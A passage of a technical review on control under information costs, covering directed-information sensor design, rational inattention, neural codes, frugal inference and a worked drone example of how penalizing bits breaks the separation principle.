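- Π is positive definite
- the block matrix with rows (Σ − Π, ΣDᵀ) and (DΣ, DΣDᵀ + Q) has no negative eigenvalue

The first condition caps the control cost. The second ensures that an observation never adds uncertainty, since DΣDᵀ + Q is the error covariance just before the observation. The last two tie Π to Σ so that the objective equals the newly gained information. In one dimension with D = Q = 1, the best Π is Σ/(Σ + 1), and the objective becomes ½ log₂((Σ + 1)/Σ).

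The information is a difference between two logarithms, which is awkward to minimize in that form. Introducing Π turns the task into a close relative of a semidefinite program, an optimization over matrices that must have no negative eigenvalues, with a determinant in the objective. Any local optimum of such a problem is also global, and standard software can find it. Once Σ is known, Σ⁻¹ − M⁻¹ gives the precision the sensor must supply in each direction, and factoring that matrix yields the sensor's coefficients and noise.

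The third step is an ordinary Kalman filter, which estimates the state from the virtual sensor's output and passes the estimate ŝ to the control law a = L ŝ.

This design stays separable because the filter is exact for the blurred data, so its belief stays Markov, and because the number of new bits depends only on the error covariances before and after each observation. Tanaka and colleagues point out that the information cost is therefore the same under every linear control law when the virtual sensor is fixed, so the best law minimizes the control cost alone.

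A more elaborate policy would not improve on the best linear Gaussian one. For any policy, even a nonlinear one, Tanaka and colleagues construct a linear Gaussian policy that gives the states and actions the same variances and covariances. A quadratic cost depends only on these, so it stays the same, and the new policy needs no more information than the original.

Their numerical example has four state components. At a cost limit of 33, the optimal design needs 6.13 bits per step and a virtual sensor that reports three combinations of the components. At 40 it needs 3.27 bits and two combinations, and at 80 it needs 1.60 bits and one combination. As the limit loosens, the agent stops observing some directions altogether rather than just observing all of them less precisely. However high the limit, it needs at least 1.17 bits per step, because the system is unstable and with less information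 the errors would grow without bound. This minimum is the sum of log₂ |eigenvalue| over the eigenvalues of D of magnitude 1 or more, and it does not depend on the noise. For the drone, D = 1, so the minimum is zero.

### The drone at a price per new bit

The running example has a real sensor with noise variance 2, so the drone can blur its readings but cannot sharpen them. Let the price be λ per newly gained bit. With the regulator's gain, the average cost is then a function of the error variance alone:

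cost(Σ) = 3 + Σ + (λ/2) log₂((Σ + 1)/Σ), with Σ ≥ 1

The lower limit on Σ is the error variance of the full Kalman filter. The function is convex, so no schedule that varies the accuracy over time can do better than a constant one. Setting the derivative to zero gives

Σ (Σ + 1) = λ / (2 ln 2)

At λ = 4 the right side is 2.885, so Σ = 1.27. A sensor with noise variance Σ (Σ + 1) would produce the error variance Σ, so the drone should act as if its sensor had noise variance 2.885. It can do this by adding random noise of variance 0.885 to each reading before filtering.

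If the formula gives a noise variance below 2, the drone's sensor cannot achieve it, so the drone does best by using every reading in full. The boundary is at λ/(2 ln 2) = 2, or λ = 4 ln 2 ≈ 2.77. Below that value, the drone keeps the full Kalman filter. At Σ = 1, slightly reducing the error variance lowers the control cost at a rate of 1 and raises the information cost at a rate of λ/(4 ln 2), which is less than 1 whenever λ is below 4 ln 2.

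| Price per new bit | Noise variance after blurring | Filter gain K | Error variance Σ | Control gain L | New bits per step | State and effort cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | −0.33 | 0.50 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| 4 | 2.89 | 0.44 | 1.27 | −0.33 | 0.42 | 4.27 | 5.95 |
| 8 | 5.77 | 0.34 | 1.95 | −0.33 | 0.30 | 4.95 | 7.34 |
| 16 | 11.54 | 0.25 | 2.93 | −0.33 | 0.21 | 5.93 | 9.32 |

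These figures are direct calculations. With the full filter, the total would be 6 at λ = 4 and 12 at λ = 16, so the reduction is under one percent at λ = 4 and 22 percent at λ = 16. The control gain is −1/3 in every row because λ does not appear in the regulator's equation.

The drone can reduce its information penalty by adding noise to its readings, but not by lowering its filter gain. A gain of 0.44 on the raw readings would give an error variance of 1.02, well below 1.27. But the sequence of estimates would still contain every reading, so each step would still add 0.5 bit of information. Adding noise and then filtering exactly also keeps the belief Markov.

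The calculation also depends on penalizing new bits rather than total information. Total information also depends on the variance of the state, and therefore on how firmly the controller acts.

### Which bits count

Tanaka and colleagues also treat systems with a real, noisy sensor, where they penalize the information that flows from the observations to the actions, rather than from the state. The optimal design is a longer chain in which one Kalman filter processes the readings, a virtual sensor takes a noisy measurement of its estimate, a second Kalman filter processes those measurements, and the usual control law acts on the result. The control gain is unchanged here too.

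Changing how information is measured makes a large difference for the drone. The first filter's estimate moves at each step by the action plus a shock of variance 1, as the drone does, so the equation solved earlier also applies to the second filter. At a price of 4, the second filter's error in tracking the first has variance 1.27. Adding the first filter's own error variance of 1 gives a total of 2.27 instead of 1.27. There is also no threshold, because the Kalman estimate is a real number with unlimited digits, and the agent will not use the infinitely many bits needed to pass it on exactly at any positive price. When the price applies to bits about the state, those digits add little to the bit count, because most of them describe sensor noise.

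Li and Kim (2026), in *Minimum Rate for Partially Observable Linear Systems with Side Information*, extend the result to a controller that has its own noisy sensor and also receives short messages from an encoder at another noisy sensor. Neither the encoder nor the controller alone can compute the best estimate from all the data, so the earlier proof does not apply directly. Their proof uses the estimate that the two could form together, which evolves as a Markov chain with Gaussian shocks. They prove that a linear encoder with added noise is sufficient, and that the controller should apply the standard regulator's gain to its estimate. For one-dimensional systems, they also reduce the choice of accuracy to a convex problem.

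Li and Kim simulate an unstable system in which any displacement grows fivefold at each step. Without a second sensor, the encoder must send at least log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits per step to keep the system stable. They find that giving the controller its own sensor reduces the information the encoder has to send, even when that sensor is the worse of the two, and that the encoder need not send anything once the cost limit is loose enough. The second sensor also allows lower control costs than any amount of communication from the first sensor could achieve.

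Directed information is an average over probability distributions, but a real link carries whole binary digits, so directed information only approximates the rate the link needs. For a visible state, Tanaka and colleagues report that the minimum rate is at least the directed information and exceeds it by less than 1 + 0.75 r bits per step, where r is the number of combinations that the virtual sensor reports. The excess is small compared with a rate of 20 bits but not compared with the drone's half bit.

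For nonlinear systems the measure survives better than the separation does. Atay, Chandrasekaran and Kostina (2026), in *Rate-Cost Tradeoffs in Nonlinear Control*, prove bounds for general control systems with a visible state, including those where no separation holds. If F is the smallest directed information per step that keeps the cost below its limit over n steps, the minimum average rate lies between F and

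F + log₂(F + 3.4) + 2 + 1/n

Over a long run, the range is 10 to 15.7 bits for F = 10 and 100 to 108.7 bits for F = 100. For F = 0.5 it is 0.5 to 4.5 bits, which is too wide to be of much use. The proof shows that a suitable code exists, but it does not give a practical code or a step-by-step design procedure like the one for LQG control. To find F, the designer has to optimize the whole rule that maps states to actions at once. That problem is convex, but for a nonlinear system it may be far too large to solve.

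### Rational inattention

Economists reached a similar problem by studying how people respond to news. *Linear quadratic approximation of rationally inattentive control problems* credits Christopher Sims with the idea of rational inattention, that people do not use all available information because processing it takes effort. In papers from 1998, 2003 and 2011, Sims developed this idea within the LQG framework, modelling people as optimizing under a limit, in bits, on how much external data they can turn into action.

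A limit on the bits per step and a penalty per bit are two ways of stating the same trade-off. In the running example, a limit of 0.42 bit per step leads to the same design as a penalty of 4 per bit, and a limit of 0.25 bit per step gives an error variance of 2.41.

The theory is popular in macroeconomics because it predicts slow responses without assuming a penalty for acting quickly. The filter gains in the table show why responses slow down. With the full filter, half of an old error remains after each step, while at a price of 16, three quarters remains. The drone therefore takes longer to detect that a gust has moved it and longer to return, although it responds to its estimate as firmly as before. An outside observer who saw only the slow return might wrongly conclude that the cost of effort had risen.

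Problems with several state variables were difficult for a long time because the agent must also decide what to pay attention to. In a working paper, Miao, Wu and Young (2019) show that the problem reduces to one from information theory, tracking a moving quantity with a limited number of bits. The published version, *Multivariate Rational Inattention* (Miao, Wu and Young, 2022), gives a three-step procedure based on semidefinite programming and derives the form of the best signals without imposing strong restrictions on them beforehand. With this approach, Miao and colleagues obtained some results in three economic models that differ in kind from those in the earlier literature.

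### Sensory codes for control and for estimation

*Optimal Neural Codes for Control and Estimation* (Susemihl, Opper and Meir, 2014) shows that the best sensor for control need not be the best for estimation, even where certainty equivalence holds and the control law does not depend on the sensor. The paper considers a population of neurons that signals the state of a linear system through spikes. Each neuron responds most strongly near its own preferred value, and the preferred values are packed so densely that the population's total firing rate is the same in every state. The error variance is random because it drops whenever a spike arrives, but actions cannot influence it because they do not change the total firing rate. The best control law is still the regulator's gain applied to the estimate.

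The best code, however, depends on the task. If a fixed number of spikes must encode two coordinates and the control cost weighs the first more heavily, the best code for control favours the first, even though the best code for estimation treats both alike. For a pair of oscillators, the best code for control put nearly all its resources into the first.

The same effect appears in a drone that moves in two independent directions. Each direction follows the equations of the running example, except that C_s is 4 in the first and 1 in the second. The designer can choose any two sensors whose noise variances multiply to 4. Equal sensors, with noise variance 2 each, minimize the summed error variance. Noise variances of about 0.59 in the first direction and 6.8 in the second minimize the control cost. Compared with equal sensors, they raise the summed error variance from 2.0 to 2.6 but reduce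 the part of the control cost due to estimation errors from 5.0 to 3.8.

In the neural model, a short time limit can also make the best tuning width for control differ from the best width for estimation over a long period. Broad tuning produces many imprecise spikes, and narrow tuning produces fewer, more precise ones. When a movement must end soon, the best width depends on how well the agent knows the state at the start. If it knows the state well, a few precise spikes are enough, but if it knows little, it needs many spikes quickly, even imprecise ones. Susemihl and colleagues also found that the width that maximizes mutual information is the best one for estimation. A designer who maximizes the information in a sensory code without weighting it by Θ can therefore choose the wrong code for control.

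### Separation inside a numerical search

In all the designs so far, the regulator can be found first and the accuracy chosen afterward, without revising the regulator. *Phase transitions in when feedback is useful* (Boominathan and Pitkow, 2021) describes a problem in which that order fails but separation still partly holds. The paper models a brain that estimates a changing quantity in the world. A higher area sends a prediction down to a sensory area, which combines it with the new observation and sends the difference back up. Both channels add noise, and both messages use energy in proportion to their squared size. The brain tries to minimize the squared estimation error plus the energy used by the two messages.

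Treating the prediction as an action brings in control theory. The prediction cannot change the world, but it changes the next upward message. If the sensory area gives fixed weights to the prediction and the observation, the problem is an ordinary LQG problem. The state consists of the world's state and the upward message, the state cost is the cost of that message, and the control cost is the cost of the prediction. The objective does not have to include the estimation error, because the best prediction requires the best estimate by the separation principle. Solving the LQG problem therefore also minimizes the estimation error. Boominathan and Pitkow obtain the solution in closed form.

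But the two weights are also choices. The weight on the observation determines how much the upward message reveals, so it acts like the quality of a sensor. The weight on the prediction determines how strongly the prediction changes the message, so it acts like the strength of an actuator. Because the regulator's equation depends on this second weight, the optimal weights and the optimal regulator depend on each other. Boominathan and Pitkow therefore search numerically over pairs of weights and solve a new LQG problem for each pair.

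The resulting strategies change abruptly. Let U be the weight on the cost of the upward message times the noise variance of its channel. For a quantity that keeps a fraction D of its value at each step, with D below 1, sending anything upward is worthwhile only if

(1 − D²) U / S < 1 / (1 + 1/SNR)

where S is the long-run variance of the quantity and SNR is the ratio of signal to noise in the observation. With Q = 1 and R = 2, U can be as high as 20 when D = 0.9 but only 0.7 when D = 0.5, since a message about a lasting quantity stays useful for longer. Sending predictions down is worthwhile under narrower conditions, and never unless the downward channel is cheaper or less noisy than the upward one. With a moderately good downward channel, as U rises from zero the best strategy goes from upward messages alone to upward messages with predictions, then back to upward messages alone, and finally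 to no messages at all.

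## How can the price of inference be optimised together with control?

A penalty on total information ties the design of the filter to that of the regulator, because the number of bits in the drone's belief depends on how firmly the drone acts. *Frugal inference for control* (Olivos-Castillo, Schrater and Pitkow, 2025) therefore designs the two together rather than in turn. It describes the whole controller by two parameters, calculates the long-run cost of any pair of values, and searches numerically for the pair with the lowest cost.

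The work first appeared in 2024 as *Control when confidence is costly*, which covered linear systems and justified its penalty on information by counting spikes in a neural network. The 2025 revision adds two nonlinear test cases, a pole balanced on a cart and the drone with two propellers, and leaves the spike count to future work. The latest version, *Principles of frugal inference and control*, presents the linear-Gaussian problem as a local approximation to a more general one. PubMed lists *Frugal inference for control* as a preprint, and there seems to be no journal version.

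### A Kalman filter for the wrong world

The controller minimizes the long-run average of

C_s s² + C_a a² + C_b I(s; b)

where I(s; b) is the total information, in bits, that the belief b holds about the state s. The agent pays this amount at every step, like rent on what it knows, and not only for the bits that the step adds.

The agent knows the true dynamics, noise variances and cost weights, and these change slowly. It computes a strategy once and runs it for a long time, so only its steady-state behaviour matters. The objective does not include the work of finding the strategy.

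In the linear-Gaussian case, the agent still updates its belief with a Kalman filter, but it may run that filter on values of D and Q that differ from the true ones. This deliberately wrong world model replaces the added sensor noise used in the earlier designs. For example, the drone would compute the sluggish filter described earlier, with a gain of 0.25, if it assumed the gusts had a variance of 1/6 instead of 1. It would then be overconfident, calculating an error variance of 0.5 when the actual value is 1.57.

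Once the filter's gain has settled and the action is a = L ŝ, the update simplifies. The predicted state is (D + E L) ŝ, with D at its assumed value, and the filter corrects the prediction by a fraction β of the prediction error. Collecting terms gives

ŝ(t) = Γ ŝ(t−1) + β o(t), with Γ = (D + E L)(1 − β)

This is an exponential filter, a running sum in which the weight on each reading shrinks by a constant factor at every step. The memory factor Γ is that constant, and the observation weight β is the weight on the newest reading. For the standard LQG controller of the running example, Γ = 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 and β = 1/2, so the estimate is half the latest reading, plus a sixth of the one before, plus an eighteenth of the one before that, and so on.

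### Following the state and the action together

With the wrong world model, the estimate is no longer Markov. Olivos-Castillo and colleagues restore the property by following the true state and the action instead. Since the action is a fixed multiple of the estimate, the filter and the control gain combine into one rule:

a(t) = G a(t−1) + H o(t)

In one dimension, G = Γ and H = Lβ. The rule computes the new action from the previous action and the new reading, without an explicit estimate. For the LQG drone, the rule is a(t) = a(t−1)/3 − o(t)/6.

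Substituting the dynamics into this rule gives a pair of equations:

s(t) = D s(t−1) + E a(t−1) + w

a(t) = H D s(t−1) + (G + H E) a(t−1) + H (w + v)

The right-hand sides contain only the previous state, the previous action and fresh noise, so the augmented state z = (s, a) is Markov for any G and H. The agent still cannot see s, but the designer can use z to calculate how the agent and its surroundings behave together.

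Let J be the matrix that carries z from one step to the next. For the LQG drone, its rows are (1, 1) and (−1/6, 1/6), and its eigenvalues are 2/3, the rate at which the displacement shrinks, and 1/2, the rate at which an old estimation error decays. The regulator alone determines the first eigenvalue, and the filter alone determines the second. If the filter uses a wrong value of D, this separation fails, because the drone's actions then affect the estimation error.

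As long as all eigenvalues of J are smaller than 1 in magnitude, the state and action settle into a stable pattern of fluctuation with a covariance matrix Z. Since one more step must leave Z unchanged,

Z = J Z Jᵀ + N

where N is the covariance of the fresh noise entering the state and the action. This is a discrete-time Lyapunov equation. It is linear in Z, and in one dimension it amounts to three equations with three unknowns. For the LQG drone, the solution reproduces the state variance of 2.8 and the action variance of 0.2, and gives a covariance of −0.6 between the two.

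Those numbers determine the whole cost. If Z_s and Z_a are the blocks of Z for the state and the action, the long-run cost per step is

trace(C_s Z_s) + trace(C_a Z_a) + (C_b/2) log₂ (det Z_s × det Z_a / det Z)

The last term is the mutual information between two Gaussian quantities, written with determinants so that it also applies in several dimensions. In the example, det Z_s × det Z_a = 2.8 × 0.2 = 0.56 and det Z = 0.56 − 0.36 = 0.20. Their ratio is 2.8, which again gives 0.743 bit.

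The formula measures the information in the action rather than in the belief. For the one-dimensional drone, these amounts are equal because the action and the belief are multiples of each other. They can differ when the state has more components than the action. The cart with the pole has four state components but only one action, its acceleration, so the rule for a(t) carries a single number from step to step. A Kalman filter carries estimates of all four components, so the search generally cannot reach the ordinary LQG controller, even with no penalty on information.

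### Searching for the best pair

Olivos-Castillo and colleagues minimize this cost by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly changes G and H slightly in the direction that lowers the cost. Throughout the search, they check that Z is positive definite and that the eigenvalues of J are stable, because otherwise the cost formula is invalid. They also monitor the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, to confirm that the search has ended at a local minimum rather than at a saddle point or on a slope.

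For the one-dimensional drone, the stable controllers form a triangle in the (G, H) plane, where G is between −1 and 1 and H is between −2(1 + G) and 0. The next table gives a direct calculation for three points inside it, with C_b = 1.

| Controller | G | H | State variance | Action variance | State and effort cost | Total information | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LQG controller | 0.333 | −0.167 | 2.80 | 0.200 | 4.000 | 0.743 | 4.743 |
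| Sluggish filter, regulator's gain | 0.500 | −0.083 | 3.94 | 0.105 | 4.571 | 0.968 | 5.539 |
| Slightly stronger response | 0.333 | −0.180 | 2.68 | 0.223 | 4.015 | 0.710 | 4.725 |

The sluggish filter is worse than the exact one but holds more information. Its estimate is almost as accurate once rescaled, and the drone wanders more widely, so there is more to know about the drone's position. Degrading the filter while keeping the regulator's gain therefore raises both parts of the cost. The change in the last row helps, because responding slightly more strongly to each reading adds 0.015 to the state and effort cost but saves 0.033 bit. A gradient search that starts from the LQG controller therefore moves away from it.

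When the search ends, the designer has G and H but not yet a filter or a control gain. Only the product of L and β appears in H, so doubling the estimate and halving the control gain would leave every action unchanged. Olivos-Castillo and colleagues therefore choose the β that minimizes the bias of the estimate. For the LQG drone, the best guess of the state given the action is −0.6/0.2 = −3 times the action. This gives L = −1/3 and therefore β = 1/2, which are the original values.

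They also work backward from the filter to the world model it implies. They keep E and R at their true values, because these are properties of the agent's own body and sensors, and solve for the assumed D and Q. To do this, they set the agent's believed variance equal to its actual mean squared error, an equality that holds automatically only for a correct model. The LQG drone yields D = 1 and Q = 1, as it should. For a lossy filter, the recovered model depends on this convention. For the sluggish filter, whose two variances are 0.5 and 1.57, the method would recover a different model from the one used to build it.

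### Can the search go wrong?

When G and H are matrices, the stable controllers no longer form a simple triangle. The average of two stable controllers can be unstable, so the problem is not convex, and gradient descent might stop at a poor solution. Researchers know fairly well when this can happen for the ordinary LQG cost, which doesn't penalise bits.

*Analysis of the Optimization Landscape of Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control* (Tang, Zheng and Li, 2021) proves that the stabilizing controllers with as many internal numbers as the system has state components form at most two connected regions. For the drone, Lβ has to be negative, so either L is negative and β is positive, or both signs are reversed and the controller keeps an estimate with the wrong sign. These two regions are disconnected because any gradual path between them would pass through Lβ = 0, where the drone drifts away.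 Both regions contain the same set of behaviours, so a search can start in either. The frugal method removes this duplication by searching over H directly.

The LQG cost also has stationary points that are not optimal. One is L = β = 0 when D is below 1, so that displacements die away without control. Changing either L or β alone leaves the action at zero, so the slope of the cost is zero in every direction, although some control would be better than none. Tang and colleagues proved that a stationary point is a global optimum if the observations can influence every internal number of the controller and every internal number can influence the actions.

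Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Escaping High-order Saddles in Policy Optimization for Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control*, later showed how a perturbed gradient search can escape the saddle points that can trap it, including some that are flat to second order as well as first. Zheng, Pai and Tang (2023), in *Benign Nonconvex Landscapes in Optimal and Robust Control*, traced the good behaviour of the non-convex problem to a convex problem underlying it, and extended the result to controllers designed for the worst disturbance.

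None of these proofs covers the frugal objective, because the logarithmic term changes the cost function and, in tasks such as cart-pole, the controller has fewer internal state variables than the theorem requires. The Hessian check confirms only that no nearby controller is better. Olivos-Castillo and colleagues were able to map the whole objective in a scalar task. They found that it was convex as long as exact inference was worth the resources it used, and that it had several equally good minima once exact inference was not. In larger systems, restarting the search from many points reduces the risk of settling on a poor local minimum but does not eliminate it.

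The requirement that Z be positive definite also excludes the controller that never acts, because its action variance is zero, which makes Z singular. In a system that is stable without control, this controller holds no information and incurs no information penalty. A controller with very weak actions still incurs a penalty, because mutual information depends on the correlation between state and action, not on the action's size. The designer therefore has to compare the optimised controller with doing nothing as a separate step.

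### Why count bits?

The price on mutual information represents the time, memory, energy, computation and other resources that a better belief requires. Olivos-Castillo and colleagues choose it because it does not depend on particular hardware. In the 2024 version, they tried to connect it to a physical quantity, the number of spikes a network of neurons needs to perform the filter's update.

In that network, two weighted sums of the firing rates encode the belief. One gives the precision, which is 1 divided by the error variance, and the other gives the estimate multiplied by the precision. The weights are positive for some neurons and negative for others, so the network needs a constant offset to keep every firing rate above zero. This offset accounts for the whole expected spike count. Its smallest workable value is, on average,

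(8 + variance of ŝ) / Σ

spikes per neuron, where Σ is the error variance. The 2024 version then showed that this number always exceeds the mutual information.

One step of that proof sets the variance of the estimate equal to the state variance plus the error variance. For an estimate scaled to minimize its error, the error variance should be subtracted instead (in the drone example, 1.8 = 2.8 − 1). If r is the ratio of state variance to error variance, this correction changes the spike count to 8/Σ + r − 1. The bound still holds because r − 1 is never less than ½ log₂ r.

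But the bound is loose, and spike count and information grow at different rates. For the LQG drone, the formula gives 9.8 spikes per neuron, against 0.743 bit of information. If the drone's error variance halved while its state variance stayed at 2.8, the spike count would rise to 20.6, but the information to only 1.243 bits. An objective that penalises spikes would therefore penalise high precision far more heavily than one that penalises bits. A lower bound also can't establish that reducing the information reduces the spike count.

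The more general objection is that counting bits does not measure operations, energy or time. The frugal controller updates its estimate with two multiplications and one addition at each step, whatever the values of Γ and β, so a drone running the frugal filter performs exactly as many operations as one running the Kalman filter. The frugal filter also requires solving a harder design problem beforehand. Conversely, a belief can hold very few bits and still take a lot of computation to reach, since the answer to a yes-or-no question is at most one bit however long the calculation takes. Physics does set a minimum energy for erasing a bit, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joule at room temperature, but ordinary processors use vastly more than that.

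The best reply is to interpret the price as a charge for representing information, not for computing it. A memory or communication channel of B bits, whatever it is made of, can hold or carry at most B bits about the state, so a belief needs at least as much capacity as its mutual information with the state. *On the Information Required for Feedback Control* (Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues, 2026) derives a related lower bound on the rate of information that a controller needs to hold a noisy system, biological or engineered, in a target steady state. That bound applies to the rate at which information flows, so it does not directly justify a charge on the amount a belief holds.

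This reading suits an agent with little memory or a slow internal link. It suits an agent with a slow processor only if more precise beliefs take more work. That is often true in problems that are not linear-Gaussian, where agents approximate the belief with many random samples. But the price per bit should then rise with precision, because the variance of an average of n independent samples falls as 1/n. Each further bit halves the typical error and so requires four times as many samples.

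The algorithm can accommodate such a price because Z contains the state variance, which determines the error variance. The designer can replace the logarithm with any function of these two variances, including the spike count, and run the same search. Olivos-Castillo and colleagues point out that their objective adapts to spikes in this way. The resulting strategy may change, though, so the choice of measure needs a justification for each kind of machine or animal. The choice also matters in a model of human learning. *Biases and Variability from Costly Bayesian Inference* (Prat-Carrabin, Meyniel and colleagues, 2021) explains people's errors in estimating probabilities as a compromise between exact inference and its cognitive cost. It considers two forms of that cost, one on precision and one on unpredictability, which lead to different biases.

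### Active inference

Active inference, a theory of brain function, also treats estimation and control as one process, but for a different reason. It holds that perception and action both minimize variational free energy, an upper bound on how improbable the agent's sensory data are under its own model. The agent can lower free energy by changing its estimate to fit the data or by acting to make the data fit its estimate.

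*Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference* (Baltieri and Buckley, 2019) compares this approach with LQG control on a simple task. A block slides on a frictionless surface from a random starting position and velocity, and the controller has to stop it at a target. The LQG controller estimated the block's motion accurately and stopped it. The active inference controller used a model in which an imaginary spring pulls the block to the target and an imaginary damper slows it down. Its estimates of position and velocity were very inaccurate, yet the block reached the target. The model predicts that the block will move toward the target, and the mismatch between that prediction and the sensor readings drives the action. If the estimates were accurate, there would be no mismatch and the controller would not act.

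Baltieri and Buckley then applied an external force that neither controller's model included. The LQG block moved away from its target, while the active inference block stayed near it. In the active inference controller, prediction errors in position, velocity and acceleration set the rate at which the action changes, so the action accumulates past errors. This is integral control, a standard engineering method that keeps increasing the correction until a steady disturbance no longer has any effect. Without integral control, if a steady wind adds 1 to the displacement of the drone in the running example at every step and the filter's model omits the wind, the drone settles on average 4 units from its post, with an estimate of 3.

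In the comparison, LQG control has a wrong model and no way to correct it. A designer who expects steady forces can add the unknown force to the state, and the Kalman filter will then estimate it along with the position. So the experiment supports integral control when forces are unknown, but it does not show that LQG control has to fail there.

Active inference and the frugal method both allow inaccurate estimates and let the goal shape the world model. In Baltieri and Buckley's active inference controller, however, the designer builds the goal into the model by hand, and accuracy carries no penalty. The frugal method starts from the true dynamics and distorts the model only as far as the penalty on bits justifies.

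## In a one-dimensional example, what exactly breaks separation?

In the running example, the joint design of filter and control gain has only two unknowns, so a designer can solve it with algebra instead of a gradient search. The solution also lets us test why separation fails. One possible reason is that a filter that uses fewer bits loses information and its belief is no longer Markov. The other is that the drone's actions change the number of bits its belief has to hold, whichever filter it uses.

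### The two conditions

Suppose that the drone filters exactly, perhaps after adding noise to its readings. The error in its estimate then has variance Σ and is independent of the estimate. At each step the estimate shrinks to (1 + L) times its value and receives a correction. The correction has variance M − Σ, which equals 1 for every Σ because M = Σ + 1. The variance V of the estimate therefore depends only on the control gain:

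V = 1 / (1 − (1 + L)²)

The state variance is V + Σ, and the total cost per step is

cost = (1 + 6L²) V + Σ + (C_b/2) log₂(1 + V/Σ)

Without the last term, the cost is a function of L plus a function of Σ, and the designer can minimise each separately. The logarithm contains both V and Σ, so the best value of each depends on the other. A penalty on newly gained information does not create this dependence, because it applies to ½ log₂((Σ + 1)/Σ), which does not contain V.

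Let κ = C_b/(2 ln 2). A small increase in Σ raises the state cost at a rate of 1 and lowers the information cost at a rate of κV/(Σ(V + Σ)). The best error variance therefore satisfies

Σ (V + Σ) = κV

unless this gives a value below 1. The sensor cannot achieve such a value, and the drone then does best with the full Kalman filter and Σ = 1.

For the control gain, the derivative of V is 2(1 + L)V². Setting the derivative of the whole cost to zero gives

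12 L V + 2(1 + L) V² [1 + 6L² + κ/(V + Σ)] = 0

and, since 1/V = −L(2 + L), this simplifies to

6L² = (1 + L) [1 + κ/(V + Σ)]

When information is not penalized, κ = 0 and L = −1/3. An ordinary regulator with state weight C_s would satisfy 6L² = (1 + L) C_s. The information penalty therefore affects the control gain exactly as an extra weight of κ/(V + Σ) on displacement would. This extra weight is the penalty on the additional bits when the state variance rises slightly. It depends on the filter only through Σ.

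Solving the two conditions together gives these designs.

| Price per bit | Control gain L | Error variance Σ | Total information | State and effort cost | Total cost | Total for standard LQG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.366 | 1.00 | 0.709 | 4.02 | 4.73 | 4.74 |
| 2.28 | −0.404 | 1.00 | 0.675 | 4.07 | 5.61 | 5.69 |
| 4 | −0.433 | 1.45 | 0.505 | 4.58 | 6.61 | 6.97 |
| 8 | −0.477 | 2.21 | 0.349 | 5.47 | 8.26 | 9.94 |

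### Firmer control with an exact filter

At a price of 1, the drone keeps the full Kalman filter and loses no information, but its control gain still moves from −0.333 to −0.366. The stronger response lowers the state variance from 2.80 to 2.67, so the same error variance of 1 now corresponds to 0.709 bit instead of 0.743. A drone that stays closer to its post needs fewer bits to describe its position to a given accuracy. The saving is only about 0.4 percent of the total, but separation has already failed because the designer now needs the price and the error variance to find the control gain.

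Olivos Castillo, Schrater and Pitkow (2024), in *Control when confidence is costly*, found the same pattern in their own scalar tasks. Their agents always used a stronger control gain than agents with no penalty on information, even where exact inference was still worthwhile. They gave the same explanation, that control lowers the penalty on beliefs by reducing the variance of the state.

### Where inference turns lossy

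As the price rises, the drone keeps the exact filter until Σ = 1 satisfies the first condition with equality, which happens at κ = 1 + 1/V. Putting this into the second condition leaves an equation for the control gain alone:

L³ + 9L² + L − 1 = 0

The relevant root, L = −0.404, gives V = 1.55 and κ = 1.645, or a penalty of 2.28 per bit. Above this penalty, the last fraction of a bit adds more to the total loss than it removes by reducing displacement and effort, so the drone lets its error variance rise. The filter changes continuously at the threshold, but its derivative with respect to the penalty jumps. Olivos Castillo and colleagues call this a phase transition.

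At a price of 4, the designer can improve on the standard LQG controller by changing the filter, the control gain or both.

| Design at a price of 4 | Control gain L | Error variance Σ | Total information | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard LQG | −0.333 | 1.00 | 0.743 | 6.97 |
| Regulator's gain, best filter | −0.333 | 1.55 | 0.556 | 6.77 |
| Exact filter, best gain | −0.448 | 1.00 | 0.643 | 6.74 |
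| Joint optimum | −0.433 | 1.45 | 0.505 | 6.61 |

Changing only the gain saves slightly more than changing only the filter. The two savings overlap because the filter has fewer bits to discard when the drone is steadier.

In the last two rows, the lossy design has a weaker control gain than the exact one, −0.433 against −0.448. It should have the stronger gain if the shift occurs because the agent raises its control gain to compensate for estimation errors, which is the second explanation Olivos Castillo and colleagues gave for the regime in which agents filter suboptimally. A less accurate filter leaves the state more variable, and when the variance is already large, a further small increase adds fewer bits. The extra weight on displacement is therefore 0.99 with the lossy filter but 1.18 with the exact one.

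### Two filters with the same cost

So far the drone has reached an error variance of 1.45 by adding noise and filtering exactly. In the frugal method, the drone applies the update ŝ(t) = Γ ŝ(t−1) + β o(t) to the raw readings, without added noise, and chooses the memory factor Γ and the observation weight β. To reach the same cost, this filter has to reproduce the variances of the state and the estimate and the covariance between them.

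This leads to two equations. The estimate must have the right scale, so that the average displacement for a given estimate equals that estimate:

Γ (1 + L) V + β (V + Σ) = V

The variance of the estimate must also stay the same from one step to the next:

Γ² V + 2Γβ (1 + L) V + β² (V + Σ + R) = V

The first equation gives Γ in terms of β. Substituting it into the second produces a quadratic equation with the solutions

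β = [V(1 + Σ) ± √(V(V − 1)(Σ(Σ + 1) − R))] / [(V + Σ)(1 + Σ) + (V − 1)R]

With V = 1.473 and Σ = 1.453, the two solutions are β = 0.32 with Γ = 0.66, and β = 0.57 with Γ = −0.24. Both filters give exactly the same state cost, action cost and total information, so the total is 6.61 for both.

There are two filters because of the term under the square root. Σ(Σ + 1) is the sensor noise at which an exact filter would have error variance Σ, and R is the actual noise. The two are equal for the full Kalman filter, so the root is zero and there is only one filter, with β = 1/2. If the drone accepts a larger error, the same error can come from giving the latest reading too little weight or too much. Olivos Castillo and colleagues derive the general result that, when some avoidable uncertainty remains, the filter equation leaves the choice of an orthogonal transformation (a rotation or reflection)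 free. In one dimension the only such transformations are multiplication by 1 and by −1, which gives the two solutions.

With the β = 0.32 filter, the drone relies mainly on its previous estimate and drifts back to its post in slow oscillations lasting about 18 steps. Successive actions have a correlation of 0.84. With the β = 0.57 filter, the correlation is only 0.08, and the average squared change from one action to the next is more than five times as large. Olivos Castillo and colleagues describe the same contrast between smooth, oscillating movement in "skeptical" agents and frantic corrections in "naive" ones.

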